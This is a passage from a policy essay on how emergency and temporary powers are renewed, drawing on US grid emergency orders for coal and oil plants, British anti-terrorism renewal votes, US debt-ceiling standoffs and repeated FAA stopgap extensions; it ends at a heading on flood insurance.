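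Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argued in a supporting brief that MISO already has a planning process to ensure enough supply, and that conditions arising in the normal course of that process can't be an emergency. At the hearing, Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the groups, compared the order to using the emergency brake to stop at a red light, Canary Media reported. The government's lawyer, Robert Stander, replied that the secretary didn't have to wait for a blackout before acting, according to S&P Global.

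On 11 September 2026 the three judges unanimously vacated the order. Judge Cornelia Pillard called Section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (CBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). She found that the situation in Michigan was not an emergency under the statute. The court also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

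The judges were deciding what the law allows, so the Midwest might still be short of power. If it is, the ruling leaves the states, the utilities and MISO to deal with the shortage through ordinary planning. The department's supporters can reply that this is too slow, since Wright says plants going through MISO's new fast-track process will take at least three years to start operating. But a power that the department has to renew every 90 days is poorly suited to a three-year problem.

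The plant is still open. The court found the first order unlawful, but its ruling didn't require an immediate shutdown, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. Several lawsuits over other plants had been waiting for the ruling. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and, while that request was pending, renewed the order again by issuing a seventh, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*.

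### A narrower use of the same power

The department has also used Section 202(c) at Wagner, where it is much easier to justify. An agreement with Maryland's environmental regulator limits Wagner's Unit 4 to 438 hours a year when it burns oil. By August 2026 the unit had used up its hours, and PJM (2026) asked the department to renew an order that let it run longer. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026), PJM can exceed the limit only when it declares or expects a grid emergency, or when it calls on the unit under the must-run settlement. In an emergency, the unit has to return to its limit once the danger has passed, and PJM must report each use to the department by the next business day.

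PJM, the grid operator, asked for the order. A study had already found that the area needed the unit, but PJM lacked legal permission to run it. POWER's *Winter Reliability Concerns Spur Fresh DOE Intervention for PJM, MISO* (2025) reports that the department had already issued similar orders for Wagner in July and October 2025. PJM asked about changing the permit limit itself, but state and federal environmental officials said this would take a long time. The emergency power is therefore indispensable at Wagner mainly because nobody has finished changing an ordinary permit.

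### Diablo Canyon

California had more warning than Maryland but still extended a plant's operation. In 2018, state regulators approved Pacific Gas and Electric's plan to close the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, when their federal licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. The plant supplied nearly a tenth of California's electricity, and the state had about six years to replace it.

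In August 2020, a heat wave caused rolling blackouts. Two years later, with replacement projects running late, the legislature passed Senate Bill 846, which allowed the reactors to run until 2029 and 2030 and offered the company a loan of up to $1.4 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom and other supporters saw the plant as insurance against further shortages and a large source of power that emits no carbon when it runs. Opponents objected to the cost and the nearby earthquake faults, and worried that keeping the plant would remove the pressure to build alternatives.

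The blackouts showed that California needed more power on hot evenings, after solar output falls. They happened while Diablo Canyon was still open, so losing its output would presumably make a similar evening worse. But batteries, imports or lower demand could fill a gap of a few hours. California has added a lot of battery storage since 2022, so a study from that year is now weak evidence about what the state will need in 2030.

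### What a credible test requires

A test of whether a power plant is indispensable must be able to show that it isn't. Grid studies have produced both results. PJM's found that Baltimore still needed its plants, while MISO allowed Campbell to close. A general warning that demand is rising doesn't meet this standard, because it would support keeping every plant in the region open.

The delegator first has to say which function it wants to protect and how well. For a grid, this includes deciding whether to connect every new data center on time. Someone then has to remove the delegate from the model, report exactly what fails, and give other suppliers a real chance to fill the gap, including with combinations such as batteries and better power lines. It helps if the people doing this don't profit from the answer. A Maryland legislator told Condon that PJM's poor planning had benefited the companies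 that own lines and plants. That is a reason to let outsiders check the assumptions in PJM's study, though it doesn't prove the study wrong.

If the delegate passes, the delegator should settle the price separately and write down what has to happen before the delegate can leave. PJM published a list with dates, which the department has not done for Campbell. But the list for Baltimore grew, and an exit condition is of little use if the delegator can keep adding to it without explaining why the earlier items were not enough. The delegator also has to redo the study at each renewal, since demand and the available substitutes change.

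Most delegators have nothing as good as a model of a power grid. For a surveillance program or an AI mandate, the nearest equivalent may be to switch the delegate off for a small part of the work and see whether anyone else can do that part.

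## When renewal becomes a formality: British emergency powers

When British ministers asked Parliament to renew the Prevention of Terrorism Acts, they described recent attacks, passed on what the police had told them, and asked members to trust their judgment. They had nothing comparable to PJM's grid study. Parliament renewed the powers every time for about 25 years.

A renewal is a formality if its outcome and terms would have been the same whatever the review found. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what legislators would have done with different evidence, but there are signs of it. Legislators may be unable to amend the proposal, or may have very little time to discuss it. Few may attend. They may learn nothing new about how the power has worked, and they may never have refused to renew it.

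These signs can also appear when nothing is wrong. If almost everyone finds a power useful and harmless, a short debate in an empty chamber is a sensible use of time. But a vote can also be easy because legislators who dislike the power fear being blamed if they end it and something terrible happens. The votes may look the same in both cases, so it helps to read what legislators said beforehand. If they call a power repugnant but let it through year after year, their votes are poor evidence that they think it is needed.

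### The Prevention of Terrorism Acts

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. According to the Global Campus of Human Rights, the government introduced the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The Act let the home secretary ban organizations and exclude suspected terrorists from Great Britain or the whole United Kingdom. The police could hold a suspect without charge for 48 hours, or for up to seven days if the home secretary agreed. Parliament had to renew the Act every six months at first, and once a year from 1976. It passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989.

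To renew the powers, the home secretary put a draft order before Parliament, which each House could approve or reject but not amend. The House of Commons often had only 90 minutes to debate it. The 1982 debate began at 11.07 pm and ended with a vote at 12.35 am, according to *Prevention of Terrorism* (1982) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Roy Hattersley, speaking for the Labour opposition, complained about the hour and said members had to vote "virtually blindfolded" because ministers couldn't disclose the evidence that would show whether the Act worked.

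The home secretary, William Whitelaw, did describe one case. Postal workers in Glasgow had found guns in parcels from Canada, the police had arrested 19 people under the Act, and courts had convicted eight of them. A Labour member asked whether the police could have done this with their ordinary powers. Whitelaw said that in general they couldn't, but that he couldn't rule it out in every case.

Hattersley called the Act wrong in principle. He said during the debate that members all hated it, "but not enough of us hate it sufficiently to get rid of it." He and the rest of Labour's leadership then abstained, and the order passed by 138 votes to 53.

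Opposition had been weaker before that. Hansard (1979) recorded 136 votes to 33 for the order, and Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism* (1981) recorded 125 to 44. A year after Labour's abstention, Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (1983) recorded 217 to 129. Labour voted against renewal in 1986, when the order passed by 169 to 109. Statewatch's *PTA debate [1991] (1)* (1991) gives 303 to 138 for 1991. Labour voted against renewal again in 1994 and 1995 but abstained again in 1996, when the order passed by 222 to 26.

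None of these votes came close to ending the Act, partly because a British government normally has a majority in the Commons. The ministers who use a power therefore also lead the party that decides whether to renew it, and the opposition can't win unless some of that party's members rebel. In the American example of a sunset, by contrast, a majority in either chamber could end a power that the president wanted to keep.

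In some years, renewal looked less like a formality because members debated at length or voted in large numbers, but the outcome was the same. In 1983, members held a long debate on the Act before they voted on the order, and it runs to more than 44,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 March 1983* (1983). More than 400 members voted in 1991, and in 1996 they debated for three hours in the afternoon and early evening.

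### What could have persuaded ministers to stop?

In 1982, Whitelaw reported that police had detained 257 people in Great Britain under the Act in the past year, the fewest since 1974. He thought this was mainly because the Act deterred terrorists, but he also cited recent bombings in London as proof that the police still needed it. In Hansard (1986), Douglas Hurd, a later Home Secretary, said Great Britain had suffered no comparable attack in 1985, and gave much of the credit to police who had used the Act to stop one.

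The IRA was observing a ceasefire in 1995, but the home secretary, Michael Howard, still asked to renew the emergency powers because the group had kept its weapons and organization. By the next vote the IRA had resumed bombing London, and in Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (1996) Howard said it would be "sheer folly" to let any of the powers lapse.

Each of these arguments is reasonable on its own. The 1995 decision looks prudent in hindsight, since a bomb in London's Docklands killed two people eleven months later. But if ministers treat both more terrorism and less terrorism as reasons for renewal, it's hard to see what review finding would lead them to end the powers. Hurd accepted the rule that special laws should continue as long as they work and "a substantial terrorist threat remains", but he didn't say how to tell when the threat was no longer substantial.

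Critics tried to test the other half of that rule, whether the Act worked. Clive Soley, a Labour member, pointed out in 1986 that of 6,098 people detained since 1974, the authorities had taken no further action against 5,324. David Waddington, a Home Office minister, replied that the police had charged 20 percent of those they detained in 1985. Gerald Kaufman, Labour's spokesman, objected more persuasively that the government kept proving that the police had used the Act, but not that they needed it. Neither side could tell whether they did, because nobody had tried to work without the powers since 1974.

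Members also knew that anyone who opposed renewal would be blamed after an attack. On the night of the 1982 debate, a bomb killed a child in Banbridge, Northern Ireland. Gerry Fitt, a Belfast member who had always opposed the Act, admitted that the day's news had almost weakened his resolve. He was convinced that the IRA had timed its attacks to keep the Act in force, because the Act helped it recruit. A Conservative, Eldon Griffiths, said Hattersley's abstention proved him unfit to be shadow home secretary. In 1996, Howard told members to ask the families of those killed in Docklands whether they supported the Act.

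A member who voted yes risked much less. The people harmed by renewal were mostly those whom the police held and then released, many of them Irish, and few voters were likely to hear about them. The renewals were therefore easy in the second sense, at least for members who said they objected to the powers and abstained.

### What independent reviewers changed

In 1981 Labour asked for an inquiry into the Act, and Whitelaw refused. He agreed the following year, just before the next renewal debate and, by Hattersley's count, 348 days after the request. He asked Lord Jellicoe, a Conservative peer, to study how the Act worked while "accepting the continued need for legislation against terrorism". Several members complained that this condition stopped Jellicoe from asking whether Parliament should keep the Act at all.

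His report still led to changes in the law. The 1984 Act, which Hansard describes as carrying out his recommendations, limited new exclusion orders to three years. The Act would expire after five years even if Parliament renewed it annually. It also extended the power of detention to suspects in international terrorism. From then on, an independent reviewer reported on the powers each year.

In his report on 1985, the reviewer, Sir Cyril Philips, made one main suggestion, that ministers stop issuing exclusion orders against people they hadn't excluded before. He argued that they now used the power so rarely that they no longer needed new orders. Hurd refused, saying he had made seven new orders that year, four more than the year before, and that the police still found them valuable. The government won the renewal vote three weeks after publishing the report.

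Kevin McNamara, a Labour member, told the Commons that governments had nearly always ignored reviewers' proposals to remove powers and had always seized on proposals to add them (Hansard, 2000). This is slightly overstated, given the three-year limit on exclusion orders. Reviewers didn't always favour restraint either, and three of them rejected having a judge approve longer detentions. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against the Act in 1988, and in the bill that replaced it in 2000 the government proposed judicial approval and dropped exclusion orders.

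That bill also ended annual renewal for most of the powers. Some members proposed a five-year sunset, but the government offered an annual report by an independent person instead. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, objected that members can read a report without having to decide anything. David Lidington, a Conservative, replied that a sunset might fool members into thinking the powers were temporary. He had a point, since the "temporary provisions" had already lasted 25 years. The special powers for Northern Ireland kept an annual vote and a five-year limit.

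### Detention and control orders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament returned to sunset clauses in a new Act that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, subject to renewal. When the renewal reached the House of Lords in 2003, only four peers spoke, including the minister who had proposed it, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Britain's highest court later found that the detention powers breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

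In 2005, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and what they could do. Thirteen members of the Commons attended the first renewal debate in 2006. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* attributes short debates partly to a lack of information. It quotes Baroness Neville-Jones, who said in a 2009 debate on a different terrorism power that she couldn't support a change that might affect security after a short debate with no briefing on the current threat. By law, that power would have lapsed unless its supporters made their case, but Neville-Jones treated renewal as the safe default and expected its opponents to prove that ending it was safe.

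The Lords came closer to refusing renewal than this record suggests. By convention they don't defeat orders of this kind, and in 2009 a motion to reject control orders lost by 135 votes to 48. But UK Parliament's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2010) records a similar motion that lost by only 57 to 49, where five peers switching sides would have changed the result. Poor attendance helps a government if nobody objects, but it also lets a small group of determined opponents come close to winning.

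Lord Lloyd, a retired judge who had led the 1996 inquiry into terrorism law, recalled in Hansard's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* (2011) that he and other peers had argued about renewal every year for six years "and achieved precisely nothing." The bill replaced control orders with somewhat milder restrictions, known as TPIMs. Ministers chose renewal every five years, saying this would allow proper and detailed consideration, and one told the Commons that he expected "a considered review" when the time came.

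The first renewal came in October 2016. A Commons committee discussed it for 32 minutes. Only 90 minutes before the meeting, the government had published figures on how many TPIMs were in force, and opposition members didn't seem to have seen them. Richard Arkless of the Scottish National Party said he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked. Five days later, the full House approved the order without debate.

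This renewal may have been easier for a better reason than the earlier ones. Labour said it supported the order, the Scottish National Party didn't force a vote, and ministers had imposed six new TPIMs in three months, so they evidently found them useful. But although ministers had more to report after five years, they reported very little of it, and the committee had no evidence on whether the restrictions prevented terrorism.

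### The Coronavirus Act

The Commons held its six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act in September 2020, March 2021 and October 2021, and kept the Act each time. Each motion covered all the Act's temporary provisions together, so a member could not vote to keep the help with sick pay but end the power to detain people who might be infectious. On the day of the March vote, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras asked whether voting every six months was a meaningful way to review the Act, in a post listed under *sunset clauses* by the UK Constitutional Law Association.

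The all-or-nothing motion probably made the reviews look less useful than they were. Ministers could also end individual provisions before the two years were up, under another section of the Act, and did. A member who objected to one power therefore had a better chance of ending it by persuading a minister than by voting against the motion.

### What a predictable vote can still do

Defenders of these procedures can argue that a review has its effect before the vote, because ministers know the renewal date, expect criticism, and may make concessions in advance. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, finds that sunset clauses in British and Australian terrorism laws have rarely ended the powers, and argues that parliaments include them to hold governments to account.

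The best evidence for this is the Jellicoe inquiry, which Whitelaw announced the week before he needed the House's approval, having rejected the idea a year earlier. In 1996, Howard said that Labour had moved from opposition to abstention because the government had agreed to Lord Lloyd's inquiry, which met one of Labour's demands. The government would probably have won both votes anyway, but it seems to have wanted broader support than a bare majority.

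Exclusion orders are weaker evidence. The number in force fell from 240 in early 1986 to 33 ten years later. Members and reviewers had criticized the orders at successive renewals, so ministers had a reason to bring lower numbers to each debate. But the number more than halved between the start of 1995 and the 1996 debate, and the ceasefire is a simpler explanation for that drop.

A renewal vote may also be useful for other reasons, even when its outcome is certain. Hurd said annual renewal reminded members that the powers were exceptional and stopped them from becoming an accepted part of criminal law. In 2000, Hughes reported an argument he had heard in Northern Ireland, that people who feel targeted by special powers may tolerate them better if the police can say the powers aren't permanent. That only works if people believe the powers are temporary. Fitt had reason to doubt it, recalling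 in 1981 that Northern Ireland's own government had renewed its special powers of 1922 at regular intervals for several years and then made them permanent.

The Mutiny Acts are a much older example. Charles I had ruled for eleven years without calling a Parliament, and after the revolution of 1688 the Bill of Rights forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. From 1689, Parliament passed Mutiny Acts, usually for about a year at a time, that let the army try soldiers for mutiny and desertion. Parliament was unlikely to leave the country without a disciplined army, so renewal was usually predictable. But the monarch had to summon Parliament to renew the Act, and members could then raise any other matter they wanted.

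The Mutiny Acts gave Parliament this influence because the Crown needed the renewal and couldn't pass it alone. A modern home secretary usually has a majority in the Commons and can tell the opposition that it will be responsible for the next bomb. Parliament would also meet whether or not the power needed renewing. An annual vote still makes the minister publish figures and defend the power in public, but the 2016 renewal shows how little of either a government can do when nobody insists on more.

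## Renewal under mutual threat: the US debt ceiling

British home secretaries could usually count on a Commons majority when they asked to renew a power. American presidents often face a House or Senate controlled by the other party, which can demand concessions in return for letting the government borrow more. Both parties know that Congress will have to agree in the end, so they fight over the terms.

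### What the limit restricts

Congress first limited federal debt by statute during the First World War, so that the Treasury could borrow without needing its approval for each new issue of debt. In 1941 Congress set an overall limit of $65 billion, and by 2026 the limit was $41.1 trillion.

A vote against raising the debt limit doesn't cancel any program, because the spending laws stay in force. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains in *Debt Limit* (2012) that Congress usually votes on the limit after its decisions on spending and taxes have begun to take effect.

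When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying bills for some months with its cash and with accounting maneuvers called extraordinary measures. One of these uses the G Fund, a retirement fund for federal employees that holds one-day Treasury securities, which count toward the limit. If the Treasury leaves part of the fund uninvested for a day, the official debt falls by that amount, and the Treasury can borrow the same amount from the public. It must repay the fund with interest once Congress raises the limit. By 1 August 2011, the Treasury had left the entire G Fund, $137.5 billion, uninvested.

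The X-date is the day when the Treasury runs out of cash and maneuvers. After it, the Treasury could no longer pay all its bills on time, and if it missed a payment on its debt, the United States would be in default for the first time. Default would badly hurt both parties. Both can also make demands, which Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model doesn't allow.

### A game of chicken

Game theorists compare this kind of bargaining to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. In the debt-limit version, the opposition holds out by refusing to raise the limit without concessions, and the president holds out by refusing to make any. The payoffs in this table are invented, and each cell lists the president's first.

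| | Opposition gives way | Opposition holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **President gives way** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **President holds out** | +2, −2 | −20, −20 |

The president should give way if he is sure that the opposition will hold out, since losing 2 is better than losing 20, and hold out if he is sure that it will give way. With these numbers, he does better by giving way whenever he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the opposition will hold out. The opposition can therefore get him to give way by making him think it might be reckless enough to let a default happen, even if he doesn't believe it wants one.

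The president may doubt that the opposition would allow a default, since it would hurt them as much as it hurts him. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed a similar problem about nuclear war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Nobody would believe a country's threat to start a war on purpose, but the country can do something that might lead to war by accident. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and thought of the brink as a slope on which both sides might slip.

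Suppose the opposition expects the president to give way eventually, unless an accident causes a default first. If it gives way now, it loses 2. If it waits, it will probably gain 2 but would lose 20 in a default, so waiting is worthwhile if the risk of default is below about 18 percent. If it would lose only 10 in a default, it would accept a risk of up to about 33 percent. Each side therefore gains by appearing to think that a default would hurt it less.

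Much about the debt limit depends on chance. The Treasury can't predict its receipts and payments exactly, so nobody knows the X-date for certain. In April 2011 it expected to run out of borrowing authority around 8 July, and a month later it moved its estimate to about 2 August. That autumn, a programming change caused the Treasury to miscalculate the debt subject to the limit by as much as $181 million for almost two months. The Treasury was far enough below the limit that the mistake didn't matter, but it might have mattered close to an X-date. A vote on the limit could also fail because party leaders had misjudged how their members would vote.

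### Three standoffs

After Republicans won the House in the 2010 elections, their leaders demanded spending cuts at least as large as any increase in the debt limit. The debt reached the limit in May 2011. On 2 August, the day the Treasury had said its borrowing authority would run out, President Barack Obama signed the Budget Control Act. It raised the limit by $2.1 trillion in three steps and capped annual appropriations for ten years. It also set up a bipartisan committee to find more savings and scheduled automatic cuts in case the committee failed, which it did. Standard & Poor's lowered the country's credit rating three days after Obama signed the law.

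In 2013, Republicans wanted to stop or delay Obama's health insurance law. Much of the government had already closed on 1 October for lack of appropriations, and the Treasury expected to exhaust its extraordinary measures by 17 October, leaving about $30 billion in cash. This time Obama refused to bargain over the limit. On 17 October he signed a law that suspended the limit until 7 February 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2025) and left the health law almost untouched. Thomas Massie, a Republican member of Congress, said "We got nothing" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

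Republicans again controlled the House in 2023 and passed a bill that would have raised the limit in return for ten years of spending caps, stricter work requirements for people receiving public benefits, and the repeal of many tax credits for clean energy. President Joe Biden initially said he wouldn't negotiate over the limit, but later did. The resulting law capped annual appropriations for two years and extended work requirements for food assistance to more people, but kept the energy credits. Biden signed it on 3 June, two days before the Treasury expected to run short of money.

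By then the Treasury's cash had fallen to about $23 billion. According to GAO's *Debt Limit* (2026), the Treasury's policy is to keep at least about $150 billion, and in recent years it has held around $800 billion when there was no standoff. The rating agency Fitch lowered the country's credit rating two months later.

Obama's refusal to bargain in 2013 seems to have worked at first, since Congress suspended the limit again the following February without winning any policy concessions. But a president's reputation for refusing to bargain doesn't necessarily pass to his successor, and in 2023 the Republicans could still hope that Biden would bargain, as Obama had in 2011.

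### What the standoffs cost

The best-known estimate, from GAO, is that the 2011 delay raised the Treasury's borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion in that fiscal year. GAO measured the gap between yields on Treasury and private securities from January to August 2011 and compared it with the gap in the previous three months. It then applied the change to everything the Treasury had issued in those seven months. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, extended the estimate to ten years and got $18.9 billion.

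GAO's newer estimate for 2011, which uses a much narrower method, is only $26 million to $27 million in 2024 dollars. It covers only securities maturing on or after the X-date, only the weeks when investors showed signs of worry (6 July to 2 August), and only the first year's interest. GAO identified those weeks by looking for when securities maturing just after the X-date began to pay more than those maturing just before it. The two groups are otherwise almost identical, so fear of a missed payment is the obvious explanation for such a gap. The same method gives $23 million to $30 million for 2013 and $43 million to $89 million for 2023.

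The new estimate is probably closer to the immediate cost of investors' fear of a default. The 2012 analysis found higher costs only on securities maturing in two years or more. If investors had feared a missed payment in August 2011, they should have worried most about securities due that month, so something else may have moved long-term yields. GAO says it can attribute costs to the standoff more confidently with its new method, but that the method may understate them. It didn't try to measure any lasting loss of confidence in Treasury debt.

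Investors bore some of the costs. In 2013, yields on the securities most at risk rose to more than five times the federal funds rate, the main short-term interest rate, which was then close to zero. A money market fund told GAO that in 2023 dealers would trade some at-risk securities only "by appointment", because they didn't want to be left holding them. Later standoffs disturbed other markets less than the 2011 and 2013 standoffs did, partly because investors had learned to avoid the riskiest securities in advance. Avoiding them protects investors, but it may also give legislators less warning that a default is near.

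Even $1.3 billion is small for the federal government. The risk of default is a stronger objection to these standoffs. If a default would cost the economy $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance of one has an expected cost of $10 billion, which nobody would see in any year when the parties reached a deal.

### Does the deadline produce better budgets?

Defenders of the debt limit think the risk brings some benefit. Dickerson and Beach (2024), in *Preparing for the Debt Limit*, argue that the limit has helped create the political conditions for deficit-reduction agreements. Their best evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, which finds that most statutory changes to budget procedure over 40 years were made in laws that also dealt with the debt limit. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, observed that the $1.3 billion cost of the 2011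 delay may be small compared with the savings from the Budget Control Act, but still thought the cost unnecessary because the parties could have reached the same deal much sooner.

The 2011 law is the defenders' strongest case. The newly elected Republican House wanted large cuts, the president and Senate didn't, and the law's spending caps would probably have been looser without the debt-limit deadline. But Congress raised the caps in the budget acts of 2015, 2018 and 2019. Each of those acts also suspended the debt limit, so the same kind of deadline helped both parties loosen the caps.

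The Congressional Research Service's finding is also weaker than it looks. Members attach other measures to debt limit increases because these are must-pass bills, whose failure legislators treat as unacceptable. Some of the budget reforms might otherwise have passed in other bills. The Service also reports the argument that reforms make it easier for some members to vote for more debt. If so, the reforms were partly concessions to win votes for the increase, and the limit didn't necessarily restrain borrowing.

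Critics say the debt limit rewards whichever side is more willing to risk a disaster. The record partly supports them, since Republicans won concessions in 2011 and 2023 that they would have struggled to get by simply proposing them. But the threat is unreliable. It failed in 2013, and Fortune notes that a similar standoff in 1995 didn't benefit Republicans and may even have helped Bill Clinton win reelection.

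The caps of 2011 and 2023 applied to annual appropriations, which the House could also bargain over without threatening default. If the parties can't agree on new appropriations each year, some agencies close. A shutdown is costly, but it threatens the programs that the parties are arguing about and doesn't stop the Treasury from borrowing to pay its existing debts. The threat of default may have won the House deeper cuts than a shutdown would have.

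### The 2025 increase and the next deadline

The suspension that Biden signed ended in January 2025, and the Treasury again turned to extraordinary measures. That June, the Bipartisan Policy Center expected the X-date to fall between 15 August and 3 October, as Fischler reported in *US default could hit during Congress' summer recess*. But there was no game of chicken, because Republicans now held the presidency and both chambers and didn't need Democratic votes. They put a $5 trillion increase in the debt limit into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that President Donald Trump signed on 4 July. The need to raise the limit didn't produce a smaller deficit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the law added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over ten years.

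The debt that counts toward the limit was $40.62 trillion on 27 November 2026 and growing by about $8 billion a day, according to *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center expects the debt to reach the limit in February or March 2027 and the X-date to fall around October, according to *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027* (Rainey, 2026). The X-date could move by months, depending on tax receipts and how the Treasury manages its cash.

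The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, so they may make the demands this time. Andrew Lautz of the Tax Foundation suggested before the vote that they could ask Trump to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, or to restore expired health insurance subsidies (Hindustan Times, *Tax expert warns US midterms could set up 2027 debt limit standoff*). Either change would normally increase spending or reduce revenue. The deadline gives bargaining power to whichever party is in opposition, whether or not it wants to reduce deficits.

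### Changing what happens if Congress does nothing

One reform would raise the limit automatically when Congress adopts its annual budget plan. If the plan implied $2 trillion of new borrowing, the limit would rise by $2 trillion, and members who objected would have to argue for lower spending or higher taxes before the government had made its commitments. The House has had a rule like this on and off since 1979, but it covered only the House's vote, and the Senate still had to pass the increase. Congress also often fails to adopt a budget plan, and in those years it would still need a separate vote to raise the limit.

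The Budget Control Act used a different solution, proposed by Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. The first $400 billion of the increase took effect at once. The next $500 billion and the final $1.2 trillion would each follow unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop an increase. Under the ordinary rule, a majority in either chamber can block an increase by doing nothing. The House voted to disapprove both increases, but the Senate didn't, and the limit went up.

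Before the last of these increases, in January 2012, the debt again came close to the limit, and the Treasury used extraordinary measures for more than three weeks. GAO's 2012 analysis found a negligible effect on borrowing costs, which GAO had expected because the law already provided for the increase. This is only one episode, but it is a rare test because it came less than six months after the 2011 standoff, with the same president and Congress, and the main difference was that the limit would rise if they failed to agree.

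Congress used a similar procedure to end the 2013 standoff but never made it permanent. The procedure lets members vote against more debt without risking a default, which may make the vote less meaningful. They would still have to vote on the spending and taxes that cause the borrowing.

Congress could also let the Treasury borrow whatever it needs to carry out the laws already in force. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects that abolishing the limit would signal to financial markets that nothing restrains US budgets, but investors may not take it that way. In April 2025 the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of senior people from banks and investment firms, concluded that the limit had no clear benefit and that eliminating it would be best. GAO also recommends replacing the limit, and points out that Congress could restrain the debt with rules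 that apply directly to spending and revenue.

Congress had not acted on that advice by January 2026. The president's party would be safer without the limit but usually needs the other party's votes to abolish it. By agreeing, the other party would give up a threat it might soon want to use.

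## Repeated short-term extensions

The law that ended the 2013 debt-limit standoff suspended the limit for less than four months. It was a stopgap, a short extension that a legislature passes because it can't agree on a longer one. Congress uses stopgaps for many expiring powers. It extended Section 702 twice in April 2026 after Republican defections defeated five-year and 18-month renewals, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

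### Why nobody's first choice wins

Suppose two parties want to renew a program for five years, one with deep cuts and the other without them. Each party controls one chamber, so neither can pass its own bill. Both prefer a three-month extension on current terms to the other's bill, and both think a lapse would be the worst outcome. They pass the extension, although it is neither party's first choice.

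The parties could compromise instead, but both may expect to do better later. Suppose they are dividing 10 points, and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of getting all 10 after the next election. Each party loses 1 point by waiting, so it values waiting at 6 points (7 minus 1). No compromise can give 6 points to both. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would value waiting at only 4, and a 5–5 split would suit both. A larger loss from delay would also help. If each lost 3 points by waiting, even two overconfident parties would value waiting at 4 and could settle.

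Stopgaps can therefore repeat for as long as both sides are optimistic and delay harms them little. A party that prefers the current terms to any deal it could get may also be happy to extend them forever. Much of the harm from delay falls on people outside the negotiations, such as home buyers and construction workers.

### Aviation, 2007 to 2012

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety in the United States. Congress has to renew the authority to collect ticket taxes for an aviation trust fund and to spend the money. After a multiyear law expired at the end of September 2007, Congress passed 23 extensions before it agreed on another multiyear law, according to a House member's count in the Congressional Record (2012). The extensions averaged a little over two months. The list in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization*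 (Elias, 2011) includes one of a single week and two of about six months.

Congress passed the first 20 extensions of the FAA's authority "without controversy", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011). In July 2011, John Mica, the Republican chairman of the House Transportation Committee, added a limit on subsidies for flights to small, mostly rural airports to the next extension. Some of the airports that would have lost subsidies were in the home states of Harry Reid and other Democratic senators, according to AIN's *Divided US Congress Ends FAA Shutdown* (2011). The parties were also fighting over a provision in the House's multiyear bill that would have made it harder for airline and railroad workers to unionize. The Senate refused to pass the extension, and the FAA's authority lapsed at midnight on 22 July.

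Air traffic controllers stayed at work, but the FAA furloughed almost 4,000 other employees and stopped more than 200 construction projects. Airlines also lost the authority to collect the ticket taxes, which typically came to about $30 on a $300 round trip. Most raised their fares by the same amount within hours, according to MPR News' *FAA shutdown to continue as Congress leaves* (2011), so passengers saved little. The government lost about $400 million in two weeks.

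Lowy (2011), reporting for the Associated Press, describes how the deadlock ended. Senate Democrats had held out partly because they feared Republicans would use the same tactic again, perhaps when highway funding expired that September. For most of the lapse, the debt-limit standoff dominated attention. Once Congress settled it, members started to hear from construction companies and workers at home. Members had also left for the August recess, and the lost tax revenue would have passed $1 billion if the lapse had lasted until they returned.

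On 5 August the Senate passed the House bill unchanged. The Democrats accepted subsidy cuts for 13 communities, but the bill allowed the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, to waive the cuts. Good Morning America's *FAA shutdown deal will end stalemate announced by Harry Reid* reported that he would waive them for at least some airports.

The new extension lasted only six weeks and left the union dispute open, so the lapse had not forced a decision on the multiyear bill. House and Senate leaders settled the dispute the following January. President Obama signed the 23rd extension on 31 January 2012, which gave them until 17 February to reconcile the rest of their two bills, according to ARSA's *Taxiing To Take-Off?*. The multiyear law followed in February. Different parties still controlled the two chambers, so neither had needed to win an election to end the series of extensions.

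These extensions also show how a renewal can change from a formality into a means of extortion. The 23 short extensions gave members 23 must-pass bills to attach demands to, when a single five-year renewal would have given them one. Most members never attached any, but one committee chairman's demands were enough to turn a routine extension into a shutdown.

### Flood insurance since 2017

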